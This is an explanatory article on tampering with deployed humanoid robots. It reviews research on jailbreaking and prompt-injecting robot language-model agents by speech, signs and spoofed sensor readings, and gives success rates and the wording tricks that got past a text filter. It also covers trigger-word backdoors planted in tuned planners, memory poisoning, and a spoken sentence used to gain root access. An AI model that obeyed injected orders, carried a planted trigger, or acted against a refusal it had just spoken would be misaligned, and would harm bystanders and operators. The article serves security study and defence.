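# Tampering with deployed humanoid robots by touch, radio and voice, and how operators defend against it

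## What is a deployed humanoid robot made of, and what counts as tampering with it?

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms, stands on two legs or sometimes on wheels, and carries its own sensors, computers and batteries. Companies now place these robots in shops, theme parks, exhibition halls, laboratories and factories, where people who do not run them can talk to them, touch them or come within range of their radios. Tampering means changing a robot's software, settings or behaviour without its operator's permission. The operator is the organisation or person who runs the robot where others meet it, such as a shop, museum, laboratory or household. A visitor is anyone who can see, touch or talk to the robot but has no authority over it.

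Whether an act is tampering depends on whether it was permitted, whatever the result looks like. If a museum allows its robot guide to dance, a visitor can ask it to dance without tampering with it. But talking the robot into leaving its post against the museum's instructions counts as tampering, even if its software is unchanged.

### Where people meet humanoids

Market researchers disagree on how many humanoid robots have shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 units from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's figure for the same months as nearly 25,000. The sources agree that shipments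 are growing. Counterpoint's later count, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), is more than 16,000 units for the third quarter and more than 38,000 since January.

Most of these robots do not yet serve the public. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60% of first-half shipments were for entertainment and performance or for research and data production. Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. That leaves at most a few per cent for all other uses, including homes, although the Chinese maker UBTECH has launched a brand for home companionship and education. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a different split from Smart Analytics Global, with over 70% in industrial and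 commercial use. The two firms may define their categories differently. Counterpoint's breakdown is finer, and IDC's figures (2026) are closer to it, with over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

The share of robots in public places is rising, though. According to IT之家, parks, shops and other public places supplied most of the growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were still largely running trials. AgiBot, the largest vendor, expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Galbot's pharmacy robots had moved from pilot to daily shop work. Unitree makes the G1, the humanoid that security researchers have examined most, but it sells relatively few machines for commercial service. Its customers are mainly laboratories, schools, developers and small buyers who want entertainment. Shoppers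 and park visitors therefore often meet a different robot from the one researchers have studied most, and findings about the G1 may not apply to it.

### The path of a spoken request

Suppose a visitor in a shop asks a robot to wave to a child. Microphones pick up the sound, and a speech-recognition program turns it into text. The text goes to a language-model agent, a language model that turns speech or text into actions by calling the robot's functions. The model also receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its role and limits, such as that it is a shop guide and must stay behind the counter. The model then calls a function such as "wave with the right arm". A planner breaks this into steps, a motion controller works out how each joint must move while the robot keeps its balance, and the motors carry out the movement. The programs exchange commands and sensor data through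 a message system called middleware.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, write the same path as a chain of functions. Slightly simplified, it runs:

o = P(s), p = G(u, o), a = Π(o, p), c = K(a, x), x′ = E(x, c)

Here s is the state of the surroundings and o is the perception software's interpretation of it. The planning module G combines o with the instruction u into a plan p, and the policy Π turns the plan and the observations into an action a. The control module K converts the action into motor commands c that suit the robot's current posture x, and execution E produces the new posture x′. The instruction is used only in planning, but the observations are used both in planning and in choosing the action, so a person who interferes with what the cameras see can influence both stages.

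Two kinds of misuse occur in this early part of the path. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do what its instructions or training forbid. A prompt injection is text or speech from the surroundings, such as a sign in the camera's view, that the model acts on as if it were an instruction from its operator. Some designers place a plan checker between planning and movement. This separate program examines the robot's proposed actions before the motors carry them out, so it is useful only if there is a plan to examine. Gong and colleagues note that language models usually do only the planning, while vision-language-action models, which map camera images and words straight to movements, cover both planning and policy. A robot that uses a vision-language-action model may produce no readable plan for the checker.

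### Computers and links inside the Unitree G1

Unitree's developer documentation describes two computers in the G1 EDU, the edition for developers. One runs Unitree's motion control program and is closed to customers; the other is for customers' own software. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart for the security company Alias Robotics. Behind the chest cover he found the main board, with an eight-core Rockchip processor, storage, memory, and a module for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The robot ran Unitree's firmware on top of Ubuntu Linux. A supervising program started network set-up and updating first, then Bluetooth and the middleware, then motion control, voice, chat and the phone link.

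The voice and chat programs on that machine ran all the time. The voice program used about 1.15 gigabytes of memory, more than any other program he lists, and the chat program stayed connected to a server outside the robot. A spoken request can therefore pass through a data centre run by someone else.

The middleware is DDS, a standard for passing messages between programs, in a form compatible with ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework. Unitree describes two modes. In one, a program publishes a stream of data, such as joint positions, and other programs subscribe to it. In the other, a program sends a request and waits for the answer, which suits occasional jobs like switching a function on. Motor and laser-scanner readings also pass into DDS. Someone who can send messages that the middleware accepts therefore doesn't need to manipulate the language model.

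The microphones are one of several places where a person can join this path.

| Entry point on the G1 | Ordinary use | Where it joins the path |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones and cameras | Conversation, view of the surroundings | At the start, before speech recognition and planning |
| Handheld controller | Starting the control program, steering, switching between standing and walking | At the motion controller |
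| Bluetooth | Adding a robot to the phone app, network settings, security verification | Beside the path, in the network settings |
| Phone app, over Wi-Fi | Live sound, video and laser scans; movement commands; joint adjustment | Through a bridge program, past the language model |
| Maker's cloud | Fault reports, software upgrades, help with remote control | Beside the path for upgrades; through the app's link for commands |
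| Ethernet port on the shoulder | Developers' own programs | Directly in the middleware |
| Main board behind the chest cover | Repair | Beneath everything, at the processor and storage |

A new robot has no Wi-Fi connection, so it receives its first settings over a short-range Bluetooth link, a process called Bluetooth provisioning. The robot must check that the phone sending them belongs to the buyer and not a stranger, which is difficult. A flaw that defeats this check may also be wormable, meaning that one compromised robot can use its own radio to compromise the next without human help.

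Accounts of the G1's cloud connection conflict. According to Unitree's documentation, the robot connects to the cloud only after the user authorises it, and the operating data it collects does not involve privacy. Mayoral-Vilches recorded lasting connections from his G1 to outside servers and reports that they carried robot state and sensor data without the user's explicit consent. He observed one robot directly in 2025, while Unitree's page is an undated general description, and the firmware may have changed between the two.

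Other makers provide similar openings. The change log in the manual for AgiBot's G2 robot (AgiBot, 2026) mentions remote control, a maintenance bay with ports, a mobile app, teleoperation (a person steering the robot from a distance) and software upgrades. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies and divided a humanoid into seven layers: the mechanical body, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the social interface. They found that security problems concentrate at the boundaries between layers. They also found many documented attacks on the social interface, where people talk and gesture to the robot, but few tested defences.

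The CVE catalogue is a public list of disclosed security flaws. Mayoral-Vilches lists several CVE entries for the G1's processor and for start-up software that the robot may use. He matched the robot's parts to the catalogue, which is weaker evidence than breaking into the robot through these flaws. One entry, for example, applies only if the robot runs an affected version.

### Three depths of tampering

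The shallowest kind of tampering changes the robot's behaviour for one conversation. A jailbroken guide robot may insult a customer or walk where it should not, but it follows its system prompt again once the operator ends the session or restarts the robot, because nothing in storage has changed.

A deeper kind of tampering makes lasting changes to settings, such as the Wi-Fi network the robot joins, the phone account that controls it, the system prompt, or the calibration of a joint. Unitree's app lets a user adjust the angle of each joint to make up for wear, and a false value there could spoil the robot's movements until somebody corrected it. Operators can usually undo such changes through the same menus if they know which setting to check.

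The deepest form of tampering is replacing the robot's software or gaining root access, which is unrestricted control of a computer's operating system. An attacker with root access can rewrite settings, read the microphones and cameras, and delete the records of the intrusion. Restarting the robot may not undo the changes. Secure boot, which checks at start-up that the software is signed by the robot's maker, should stop altered firmware from loading, but it doesn't stop genuine software from reading a false setting. After such an attack, the operator has to reinstall the software from a trusted copy, and may need the maker to do it.

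Depth measures how hard a change is to undo, not how much harm it does. A single sentence that makes an arm swing can injure a bystander at once, while an intruder with root access may do nothing visible for months. A shallow change can also become a lasting one if a language-model agent remembers past visitors, because words from one conversation can then affect the next. If the agent can run programs or edit files, a spoken sentence might cause even deeper changes. The usual way to keep these levels separate is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task needs. For example, a program that handles greetings does not need permission to rewrite firmware.

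### Who can reach the robot

Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because the robots work outside secured facilities and people can approach them directly. How much a person can do to a robot still depends on how they reach it.

A passer-by has a few seconds or minutes with the robot and can use their voice, a phone with Bluetooth and perhaps a written sign. An invited user has the operator's permission to talk to the robot at length, or to hold the controller or use the app for a while, as at a school demonstration. Someone on the same network, such as a customer on a shop's guest Wi-Fi if the robot is connected to it too, may never see the robot. A person alone with the robot, such as a cleaner, a repairer or a night guard, can use its ports and open its covers without being seen.

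Rental puts many more people in that last position. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes renting as a key business model for live shows and automated shops. A rented robot may spend one weekend with one customer's staff and the next with another's, and the second customer has no simple way to know what the first did to it.

Gong and colleagues grade access differently, by how much of a component's workings an attacker or defender can see, from nothing to everything. Their scale suits attacks on AI models, but for a robot in a public hall it leaves out the attacker's time, distance and privacy, which often determine whether an attack is practical.

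### Why the owner is a separate case

Owners modify their own robots, and makers help them. Unitree tells customers how to connect a computer to the port on the G1's shoulder and control the robot's movement with their own programs, and researchers buy the robot largely for that reason. An owner who operates the robot gives permission by making the change, so it isn't tampering under the definition above, even if the owner replaces software that the maker wanted to keep closed. The change may still breach a contract or a safety certificate, or endanger visitors, but the wronged party and the remedy are different. A maker that sealed every port to keep out strangers would also lock out the laboratories that form much of its market.

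The cases are still related in two ways. When the owner and operator are different parties, as in rental, a customer who alters the robot does so without the owner's consent and perhaps against the interests of the next operator. Someone can also buy a G1, study it for months with every cover off, and then use what they learned on another person's robot that runs the same firmware.

Security researchers mostly have the same access to a robot as its owner. Mayoral-Vilches, for example, had his G1 hanging in a support harness with its chest open, which a passer-by would not have. Such work can show that a flaw exists, but whether it also shows that a visitor could exploit the flaw in two minutes in a crowded shop depends on the conditions of each test.

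The table pairs each type of person with each depth of tampering. Each cell gives the route that person would have to try. Whether the route works depends on the robot's model, its firmware and how the operator has set it up.

| Person | Behaviour in one conversation | Lasting settings | Software or root access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Speech, or a sign in the camera's view | Bluetooth provisioning | A flaw in the Bluetooth or speech software |
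| Invited user | Longer conversation, controller, app | App settings, the agent's memory | A flaw in the app link or in functions the agent can call |
| Person on the same network | Commands through the middleware | Settings that network services expose | A flaw in a network service |
| Person alone with the robot | Speech or controller, without witnesses | Joint calibration, pairing with a new phone | Service ports, main board, storage |
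| Owner who operates the robot | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted by the owner; the maker may object |

People can also move between rows. A passer-by who changes the robot's Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth can connect it to a network they choose, and then has the same access as anyone else on that network, even from a car outside.

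## What can a person change by talking to a robot or showing it words?

A person can sometimes change what a robot does next just by speaking to it or showing it written words. In most published tests, the change lasts for one task or conversation and doesn't alter the robot's software. Longer effects require something more, such as an agent with a memory or a model that someone had already altered. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, wheeled robots and robot dogs, and the best-known case with a humanoid is a staged video.

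### Why the model cannot tell who is giving the order

A language-model agent receives all its input as one sequence of text. The operator's system prompt usually comes first, followed by the visitor's words as transcribed by a speech recogniser. In some robots, the sequence also includes text that a camera program read from a sign, or a description of nearby obstacles. Markers separate the operator's part from the rest, and developers train models to give that part more weight. This training makes the model more likely to follow the operator but doesn't guarantee it. An operating system attaches permissions to an account, so a forbidden request fails however it is worded. A language model has no such mechanism, because it processes the system prompt and the visitor's words in the same calculation.

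Transcription also removes the voice and other clues that a person would use to recognise a speaker. The same sentence from the manager and from a customer gives the model the same input, unless the operator adds a program that identifies speakers. The model can't ignore visitors' instructions altogether, because a guide robot is there to do much of what visitors ask. It has to separate acceptable requests from the others mostly by their wording.

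*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems, collected up to August 2026. It describes the general problem as content that acquires physical authority. A robot's camera software may read a malicious sign correctly, but the model then mistakes the text for a command. Sharper cameras and better text recognition therefore don't help, and may make the attack more reliable. The review separates this from sensor interference, where light or noise makes the robot perceive something that isn't there.

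### Why a refusal in words need not stop an action

An agent usually produces two kinds of output, a sentence for the loudspeaker and a function call for the planner. Different programs receive them, and the sentence doesn't cancel the call unless other software compares the two. A robot can therefore say it must not do something and then do it. Liu and colleagues credit *BadRobot*, a 2024 study of jailbreaks by voice, with drawing attention to this mismatch. They argue that testers must follow an attack through the plan and the movement to the final state of the room, because counting spoken refusals is a poor way to measure what the machine did. A vision-language-action model may produce only movement, with no spoken refusals to count.

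The harm in a robot's action also depends on where it happens. Developers teach chatbots to refuse requests whose harm is visible in the text, such as instructions for making a weapon. "Put the kettle down on the left" looks harmless as text even when a child's hand is on the left, so a visitor may not need a trick to get a robot to accept it. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* contrasts robots that take such requests with factory arms, whose paths engineers can map in advance and fence off with a cage or a laser tripwire. A robot that makes its own plan for each request has no fixed path to fence off.

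A spoken refusal also applies only to the request that prompted it. If the visitor rephrases the request, the model computes a new answer, and the earlier refusal is only part of the text it takes as input.

### Role-play and persuasion

Role-play is one of the oldest ways to get around a chatbot's limits. The user asks for a scene, a script or a character, and the model writes as fiction what it would refuse as a plain request. A common explanation is that training includes many examples of helpful storytelling as well as examples of refusal, and a fictional frame makes a request more like the storytelling examples. When the model controls a robot, it can make function calls as part of the story, and the motors carry them out like any others.

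A 2024 experiment established that prompts can jailbreak robots controlled by language models. Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model writes prompts for the robot's model, reads the replies and revises its wording until a prompt works. The researchers gave it a list of the functions the target robot could execute, so that the output would run as code. A second model checked whether the robot could physically do what the prompt asked. One successful prompt presented the request as help with a science-fiction script.

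RoboPAIR succeeded against all three of its targets within days. With Unitree's Go2 robot dog, the researchers could only send prompts and read responses. They knew part of the code for the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, and had full access to Nvidia's Dolphins driving model, which they tested in a simulator. The systems accepted requests to collide with pedestrians, drive off a bridge and look for harmful places to set off a bomb. Some jailbroken models also gave suggestions beyond the request, such as how to use desks and chairs as weapons.

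Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, points out that the 100% success rate in the RoboPAIR tests came from only five trials, and that the researchers fed their prompts in directly instead of through a microphone or camera. A passer-by in a noisy hall has neither clean input nor days for an automated search, but could reuse wording that somebody else found if the robot runs the same model with similar instructions. The jailbreak ends with the session, but any damage the robot caused remains.

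### The humanoid with the BB gun

In December 2025 a clip spread of a humanoid robot shooting a man after he asks it to play a role. The original is a video by the YouTube channel InsideAI, "ChatGPT in a real robot does what experts warned". PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* describes the full scene. The host, Jason Howell, talks to a robot named Max, which appears to be a Unitree G1. Scan 3XS, a computer and robotics firm, supplied the robots, and ChatGPT generates Max's replies. Max is holding a BB gun, an air gun that fires small pellets.

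Howell invites the robot, Max, to shoot him, and it declines. He threatens to switch off all AI, including Max, unless it shoots. It declines again, mentions its safety features and confirms several times that nobody can get round them. Then he asks it to play a robot that would like to shoot him. Max agrees cheerfully and fires at his chest. VnExpress' *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* repeats the story from another news site, so it adds no independent evidence.

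The dialogue is believable. When a user asks a language model whether its safety features are unbreakable, it generates a likely answer without inspecting its own software. The repeated assurances were therefore not evidence of what the reply to the role-play request would be.

The published accounts do not establish what moved the arm. PC Gamer says that a human was "helping to send commands" without interfering with the AI's instructions. Robohorizon's *AI 'Jailbreak' Hype Masks Real Robot Threat* (2025) says that the scene was staged and heavily edited, with a person steering the robot from a distance, but offers no evidence for the steering. It also argues that the basic G1 arm has only five joints and lifts about 2 kilograms, and that the standard grippers are poorly suited to aiming a weapon. These limits are a reason to doubt that the robot aimed skilfully by itself, but they don't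 settle who started the movement, since a prepared gesture towards a cooperative host needs little skill.

ChatGPT may have called a shooting function, a person may have started a recorded movement after hearing the model agree, or a person may have steered the arm throughout. PC Gamer's wording best fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. A log of function calls with uncut footage would show which happened, but neither outlet presents one. Without that, the clip is evidence that a role-play request changed what a ChatGPT character said, but not that a language model fired a gun.

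Howell was running the robot and asked for the shot, so this wasn't tampering either. Nothing in the accounts suggests that any change to the robot outlasted the scene. A visitor who said the same words to a shop's guide robot could only get it to make movements that its agent has functions for.

### Orders hidden in speech and on labels

Persuasion means trying to convince the model in conversation, whereas prompt injection disguises an order as the operator's. The two overlap when a visitor speaks to a robot, because the robot already takes spoken requests from visitors.

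Dorzhiev's *RIPA*, from June 2026, is the most detailed measurement of injection through a robot's senses. It tested a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled robot controlled through ROS 2, only in simulation. A program read the text on an object from the camera image and passed it to a language model. The model answered with one of a few fixed labels, such as "go to zone A" or "go to zone B", and ordinary code turned the label into wheel speeds. An attack counted as successful when the robot headed for zone B although its task was to go to zone A.

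Dorzhiev considers three attackers:

- someone who can enter the robot's surroundings and place, alter or replace the text on objects;
- someone who knows the rules of the robot's text filter and words messages to get past them;
- someone who can send messages over the robot's middleware, for instance from a compromised program on board or from the same network.

None of them can see or change the robot's own code, the language model or its prompts.

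The basic test used three kinds of message: an open instruction to drop earlier instructions, a new line that imitated a system message, and an imitation of the markers that separate instructions from other text in some models' input. Each kind ran 100 times on each of five models, with the same settings and system prompt. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot went to the wrong zone.

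| Model | Open override | Imitated system message | Imitated instruction markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99 | 93 | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Overall the attacks succeeded in 83.5% of runs. The open override never worked on two of the models, but the imitated formats worked on them every time. Dorzhiev suspects that their training concentrated on the typical vocabulary of override attempts, but did not test this. The smallest model, with about 4 billion parameters, did as badly as the one with 70 billion. The table cannot show how size affects resistance in general, because it includes only one model of each size, and the models came from different families and partly ran on different hosting services.

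The same attack had seemed to work every time in a first trial of five runs. Over 100 runs it succeeded 61% of the time, with a margin of roughly ten points either way. Dorzhiev argues from this result that each test needs at least 100 runs, which few studies of physical robots could manage. The failures include 15 runs in which the model's server answered too late.

The robot's design in *RIPA* makes the attacks look a little stronger than they are. The robot takes its orders from the words on the object, so the hostile messages contain one instruction for zone A and another for zone B, and the test measures which one the model obeys. Someone who could replace the label could presumably just write "zone B". A warehouse where the label on a box decides where the robot goes has this weakness with or without a language model. The results are more informative about robots that read labels but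 take orders from elsewhere, and only to the extent that label text and orders end up in the same place. They do in Dorzhiev's system, where printed words and transcribed speech arrive through the same message channel, under the same name.

#### Speech

For the spoken version, a text-to-speech service converted the three messages to sound files. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribed each file once, and each transcript went to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The open override and the imitated system message succeeded in all 30 runs, and the imitated markers succeeded in 29, with one late answer.

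Whisper transcribed that last message with a word error rate of 92%, counting wrong, missing and added words against the original, and none of the imitated markers survived. The order to go to zone B was still recognisable, and the model followed it. The spoken attack worked more often than the written one, which DeepSeek had resisted in about a quarter of the runs. Perhaps the transcript had lost the odd punctuation that made the written message look suspicious, though this is a guess. Either way, an operator should not expect mishearing to protect a robot, since a speaker only has to get the sense across.

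The experiment used a fixed transcript, with no microphone, distance, background noise or second voice, so the 30 runs measured the model's response and not the speech recogniser's reliability. On a shop floor, some attempts would fail, but a person could repeat the sentence until it worked.

#### Printed words

Dorzhiev's test of printed words provides weaker evidence. It used five computer-generated images, each a strip of clean text, one of them blurred. The text reader recovered the message from all five. A plan to repeat the test with a real camera failed, largely because of a slow USB connection.

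Much more can go wrong with a real sign. Liu and colleagues write that a physical attack has to work despite differences in viewing angle, distance and lighting, and despite objects in the way. Dorzhiev cites *CHAI*, in which researchers used a program to search for effective wording and then placed the resulting prompts in a robot's physical surroundings. Simply holding a card in front of a camera costs little to try.

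Unlike speech, a sign stays in place, and every robot that passes reads it. The sign doesn't change the robot itself, so restarting the robot doesn't help, and someone has to find the sign and take it down.

#### False sensor readings

The third attacker fakes sensor readings instead of giving the robot words. In *RIPA*, a program summarised the laser scanner's readings as a short text listing each of eight directions as clear or blocked, and this text went into the system prompt. Dorzhiev sent false scanner readings over the middleware. When they showed one obstacle in front, the model turned the robot left. When they showed obstacles everywhere, or everywhere except straight ahead, it stopped the robot. The attack worked in all 90 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

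The model responded sensibly in most of these runs, since a robot should stop when its readings show obstacles all around it. The perfect score shows that nothing checked the readings against the camera or the readings from a moment before. Dorzhiev also acknowledges that anyone with this access could send movement commands directly, since both the readings and the commands rely on middleware without authentication. False readings are harder to notice afterwards than direct commands, because the robot's log will show a sensible reaction to an obstacle. The false readings lasted only as long as the attacker kept sending them.

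#### What the text filter stopped and missed

Dorzhiev also built a filter, which he calls a firewall, between the text sources and the controlling model. Its first stage uses fixed rules to search for words and layouts typical of injections, and it blocks any message that names both zones. Messages with nothing suspicious pass immediately. Other suspicious messages go to a second stage, where another language model classes them as safe or malicious. If an error occurs there, the filter blocks the message.

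The filter blocked every message of the kinds it was built to stop, including the four hostile images, and let through all 20 ordinary commands in the test. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised messages and sent each 30 times. Of the 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) got through and moved the robot to the wrong zone. Dorzhiev withdrew an earlier figure of 52.6%, which came from an evaluation with a simplified version of the filter.

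All 58 successes came from two messages. One used a synonym missing from the word list and worked 30 times out of 30. The other split its words with hyphens and worked 28 times. Three more messages passed the filter, but the controlling model did not act on them. The filter caught the remaining 14, including invented corrections from a supervisor and false claims of administrator rights.

The two successful messages never reached the judging model in the second stage because the rules didn't flag them as suspicious. The protection therefore depended on how complete the word list was, and an attacker who knows the list can look for a word that isn't on it.

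Most of the good results depended on the rule against naming both zones, which suits a robot with two destinations. In a museum, a visitor might innocently name two places by saying "not the café, the toilets". The 20 ordinary commands each named one zone, so the test doesn't show how often such a rule would block honest requests there. The false scanner readings bypassed the filter completely because it inspected only the text from objects and speech.

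### Sounds that people do not notice

People nearby can overhear a visitor who injects instructions by voice. Research on phones and smart speakers found ways around this years before the present robots appeared. In 2017 a group at Zhejiang University published *DolphinAttack*, in which they moved spoken commands to frequencies above human hearing. The electronics of a small microphone distort such a signal slightly, and the distortion recreates the command inside the device, where the speech recogniser treats it like any other sentence.

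Two years later, researchers in Japan and the United States did something similar with light in a project called *Light Commands*. They varied a laser's brightness in step with a recorded command and pointed it at the microphone, whose membrane responded as if to sound. The method worked from tens of metres away and through a window.

A related technique hides a command inside ordinary-sounding audio. Surve and colleagues' review of humanoid security mentions this technique and inaudible commands that get past voice authentication, but as findings from other research. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of ultrasonic or laser commands on a humanoid robot. Both could plausibly work, since humanoids also listen through microphones, but the outcome would depend on the model. Motors and fans add noise, covers may shield the microphones, and a laser is hard to keep aimed at a robot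 that turns its body. Some robots also compare signals from several microphones, and a laser that reaches only one could produce an implausible signal.

If the command got through, the robot would receive it as a transcript like any other, and its response would be the one Dorzhiev measured for speech. The effect would end when the conversation did. Hiding the command helps an attacker less here than with a phone in someone's pocket, because anyone may walk up to a public robot and talk to it. It would help more where staff listen in, or where a robot accepts orders only from certain voices.

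### A trigger word planted by the supplier

In every case so far, the person who spoke or wrote the words also caused the misbehaviour. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, studied a case in which these are two different people. One person alters the robot's planner before delivery so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular word, which someone else may later say.

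The planner in the *MuTRAP* experiments combined a large language model on a central server with a soft prompt added by each robot. A soft prompt is a small set of learned numbers that goes in front of every request and adapts the general model to the robot's own job, such as kitchen work. Companies can hire others to tune the soft prompt. The attacker either supplies the tuning data or does the tuning, and has no access to the robot's hardware or the central model.

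Tuning means adjusting the soft prompt until the model's plans come close to the desired ones. The attacker gives it two goals at once, which in slightly simplified notation are:

minimise E[L(F(x), y)] + E[L(F(x ⊕ τ), y′)]

F is the central model, x is the request together with the soft prompt, and y is the correct plan. The trigger word is τ, ⊕ adds it to the request, and y′ is the attacker's harmful plan. L measures how far the model's plan is from the desired one, and E is the average over the training examples. The first term trains the model to plan correctly when the trigger is absent, so that the attack goes unnoticed. The second trains it to produce the harmful plan when the trigger is present. In most experiments, a tenth of the training data contained a trigger.

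Al Nahian and colleagues tried this on seven language models, with two trigger words each. When the request contained a trigger, the models produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without one, their output was safe in at least 99.4%. Several of the planners also carried out six household tasks in a simulator, without triggers, and the tampered planners did about as well on average as the clean ones. The clean planners averaged only 37% to 69%, so an operator used to frequent failures would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

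If a backdoor's triggers are badly chosen, a bystander could set it off by accident without knowing why. When the researchers planted ten hand-picked triggers, the model also reacted to unrelated words in up to 71.6% of tests. When a program first searched for suitable triggers, this fell to 2.5%, and even the least reliable of the ten triggers still worked 97.5% of the time.

The physical demonstration used a robot arm with a gripper on a wheeled Segway base, with a camera overhead. Toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a model hand lay on the table. The request was to serve an apple, with the trigger added. The planner had the robot find the apple, put it on the board, pick up the knife and cut the model hand. Popular Science reported the demonstration and mentioned PROTEA, a plan checker from the same laboratory that evaluates each step in light of the earlier ones.

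The article says that the robot heard the trigger in a spoken request, whereas Al Nahian and colleagues describe it as text added to the input. The difference matters for a visitor speaking to the robot, because a speech recogniser may turn an invented word into a familiar one, and the trigger then has no effect. The article also warns of compromised models from third parties. That is a fair general concern, but in this experiment the third party's central model was clean and the fault was in the small tuned part.

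It is unclear how often the physical attack worked. Al Nahian and colleagues describe one task but don't give the number of trials in their main text. Other recent physical demonstrations also report few counts, and the InsideAI video shows its humanoid firing in only one scene. The high percentages for *MuTRAP* come from generated plans, and a robot could still fail to carry one out, for example by dropping the knife.

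Whoever tuned the planner did the tampering here. The speaker only triggered it, perhaps knowingly, perhaps by accident. After the harmful plan, a request without the trigger gets a normal answer, but the planted behaviour remains through every conversation and restart until the operator replaces the soft prompt. Secure boot would not catch it if the maker had signed the tuned planner in good faith. Liu and colleagues therefore class planted triggers as supply-chain attacks, even when ordinary words activate them.

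### When the robot remembers

If a robot has memory, an ordinary visitor can also affect what it does after they leave. Some agents store notes about earlier conversations and add them to the model's input later, so that the robot can greet a regular customer or recall where it left a tool. If a visitor gets a false rule into those notes, the model may read it next week in front of a different person, next to the operator's instructions and with nothing to show where it came from. Ending the session or restarting the robot wouldn't remove the rule. The operator would have to read through the notes and delete it.

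Liu and colleagues count long-term memory, middleware and communication between robots among the least studied parts of these systems. They add that the number of papers reflects researchers' attention rather than the danger, so a lack of tests doesn't show that these parts are safe.

If a robot's agent can run commands on its own computer, a person can also use words to tamper with the robot's software. In the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, researchers report doing this to a Unitree humanoid with a single spoken or typed sentence.

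## Can a spoken sentence give someone control of the robot's software?

Yes, a spoken sentence can do this on at least one maker's humanoids. DARKNAVY, an independent security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, reported in December 2025 that it had gained root access to a Unitree humanoid by giving the robot's language-model agent a single sentence. The firm's researchers also took over Unitree humanoids on a stage in Shanghai and in front of a journalist. Some later reports conflate these occasions, but each is evidence of something different.

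### How an injected sentence becomes root access

An injected sentence can only make an agent do what its functions allow, so it becomes an attack on the software when one of those functions gives access to the operating system.

Makers have ordinary reasons to include such functions. Users may want to ask a robot to turn up its volume, join another network, start a program or explain why one failed. Letting the agent run commands on the robot's computer covers all these requests at once, including ones the maker hasn't thought of. The attack then has three steps:

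1. The model treats the visitor's words as a permitted request and produces a function call, with some text attached.
2. An ordinary program on the robot receives the call and carries it out, without checking who asked for it.
3. The operating system checks the permissions of that program. If the program runs as root, every command goes through.

The operating system works as designed in the last step, because the account it checks belongs to the agent's program, not to the visitor. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Better training might make the model accept these requests less often, but it wouldn't change the program's permissions.

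In the summary of their congress talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, the researchers write that they jailbroke the agent and then "pivot" to running code as root. That wording fits two designs. The agent may have had a function for running commands, so the spoken sentence only had to get the model to use it. Or a harmless-looking function, such as one that plays a named sound file, may have passed the model's text to the operating system unchecked. The maker would have to remove or restrict the first kind of function, but could keep the second and check the text it receives. Either way, the attacker goes from the shallowest kind of tampering to the deepest, and giving the agent's program only the privileges it needs would limit the damage.

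### What the researchers presented at the congress

Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao gave their talk on 28 December 2025 at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. In just under an hour, they described the attack on the agent and flaws in Unitree's Bluetooth, cloud service, WebRTC link (a standard for live video and data) and LoRa (a low-power radio standard).

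Preparing the attacks took far more work than speaking a sentence. The team inspected the hardware, extracted the firmware, analysed radio signals and unscrambled programs that Unitree had protected against copying and study. Attackers need their own robot and plenty of time to do this, but others could then reuse the sentence for as long as it worked.

The LoRa flaw let the researchers steer the robot but didn't give them access to its software. According to heise's *39C3*, a German news report on the talk, the radio link had no encryption and very weak authentication. A recorded demonstration showed an attacker steering a G1 without touching it or knowing its pairing password. An operator who sees a robot walk off therefore can't tell from the movement whether somebody has root access or is only using the radio. The difference matters because reinstalling the software would remove an intruder's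 changes but leave the radio flaw in place.

### What the cloud flaw added

A speaker must be within earshot of the robot, and someone who types must have a way to send it text. A separate flaw in Unitree's cloud management service removed these limits. The researchers write that by combining the two flaws, they could take complete control of a robot over the internet, including a command line with root access, the live camera picture and the loudspeaker.

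The attackers probably used the cloud flaw to reach a robot they didn't own, then used the injected sentence to get root access to it. Without the cloud flaw, they would have had to stand near the robot or join its network. A stranger who got in through the cloud but couldn't inject commands might have only the functions that the service offers to an ordinary owner.

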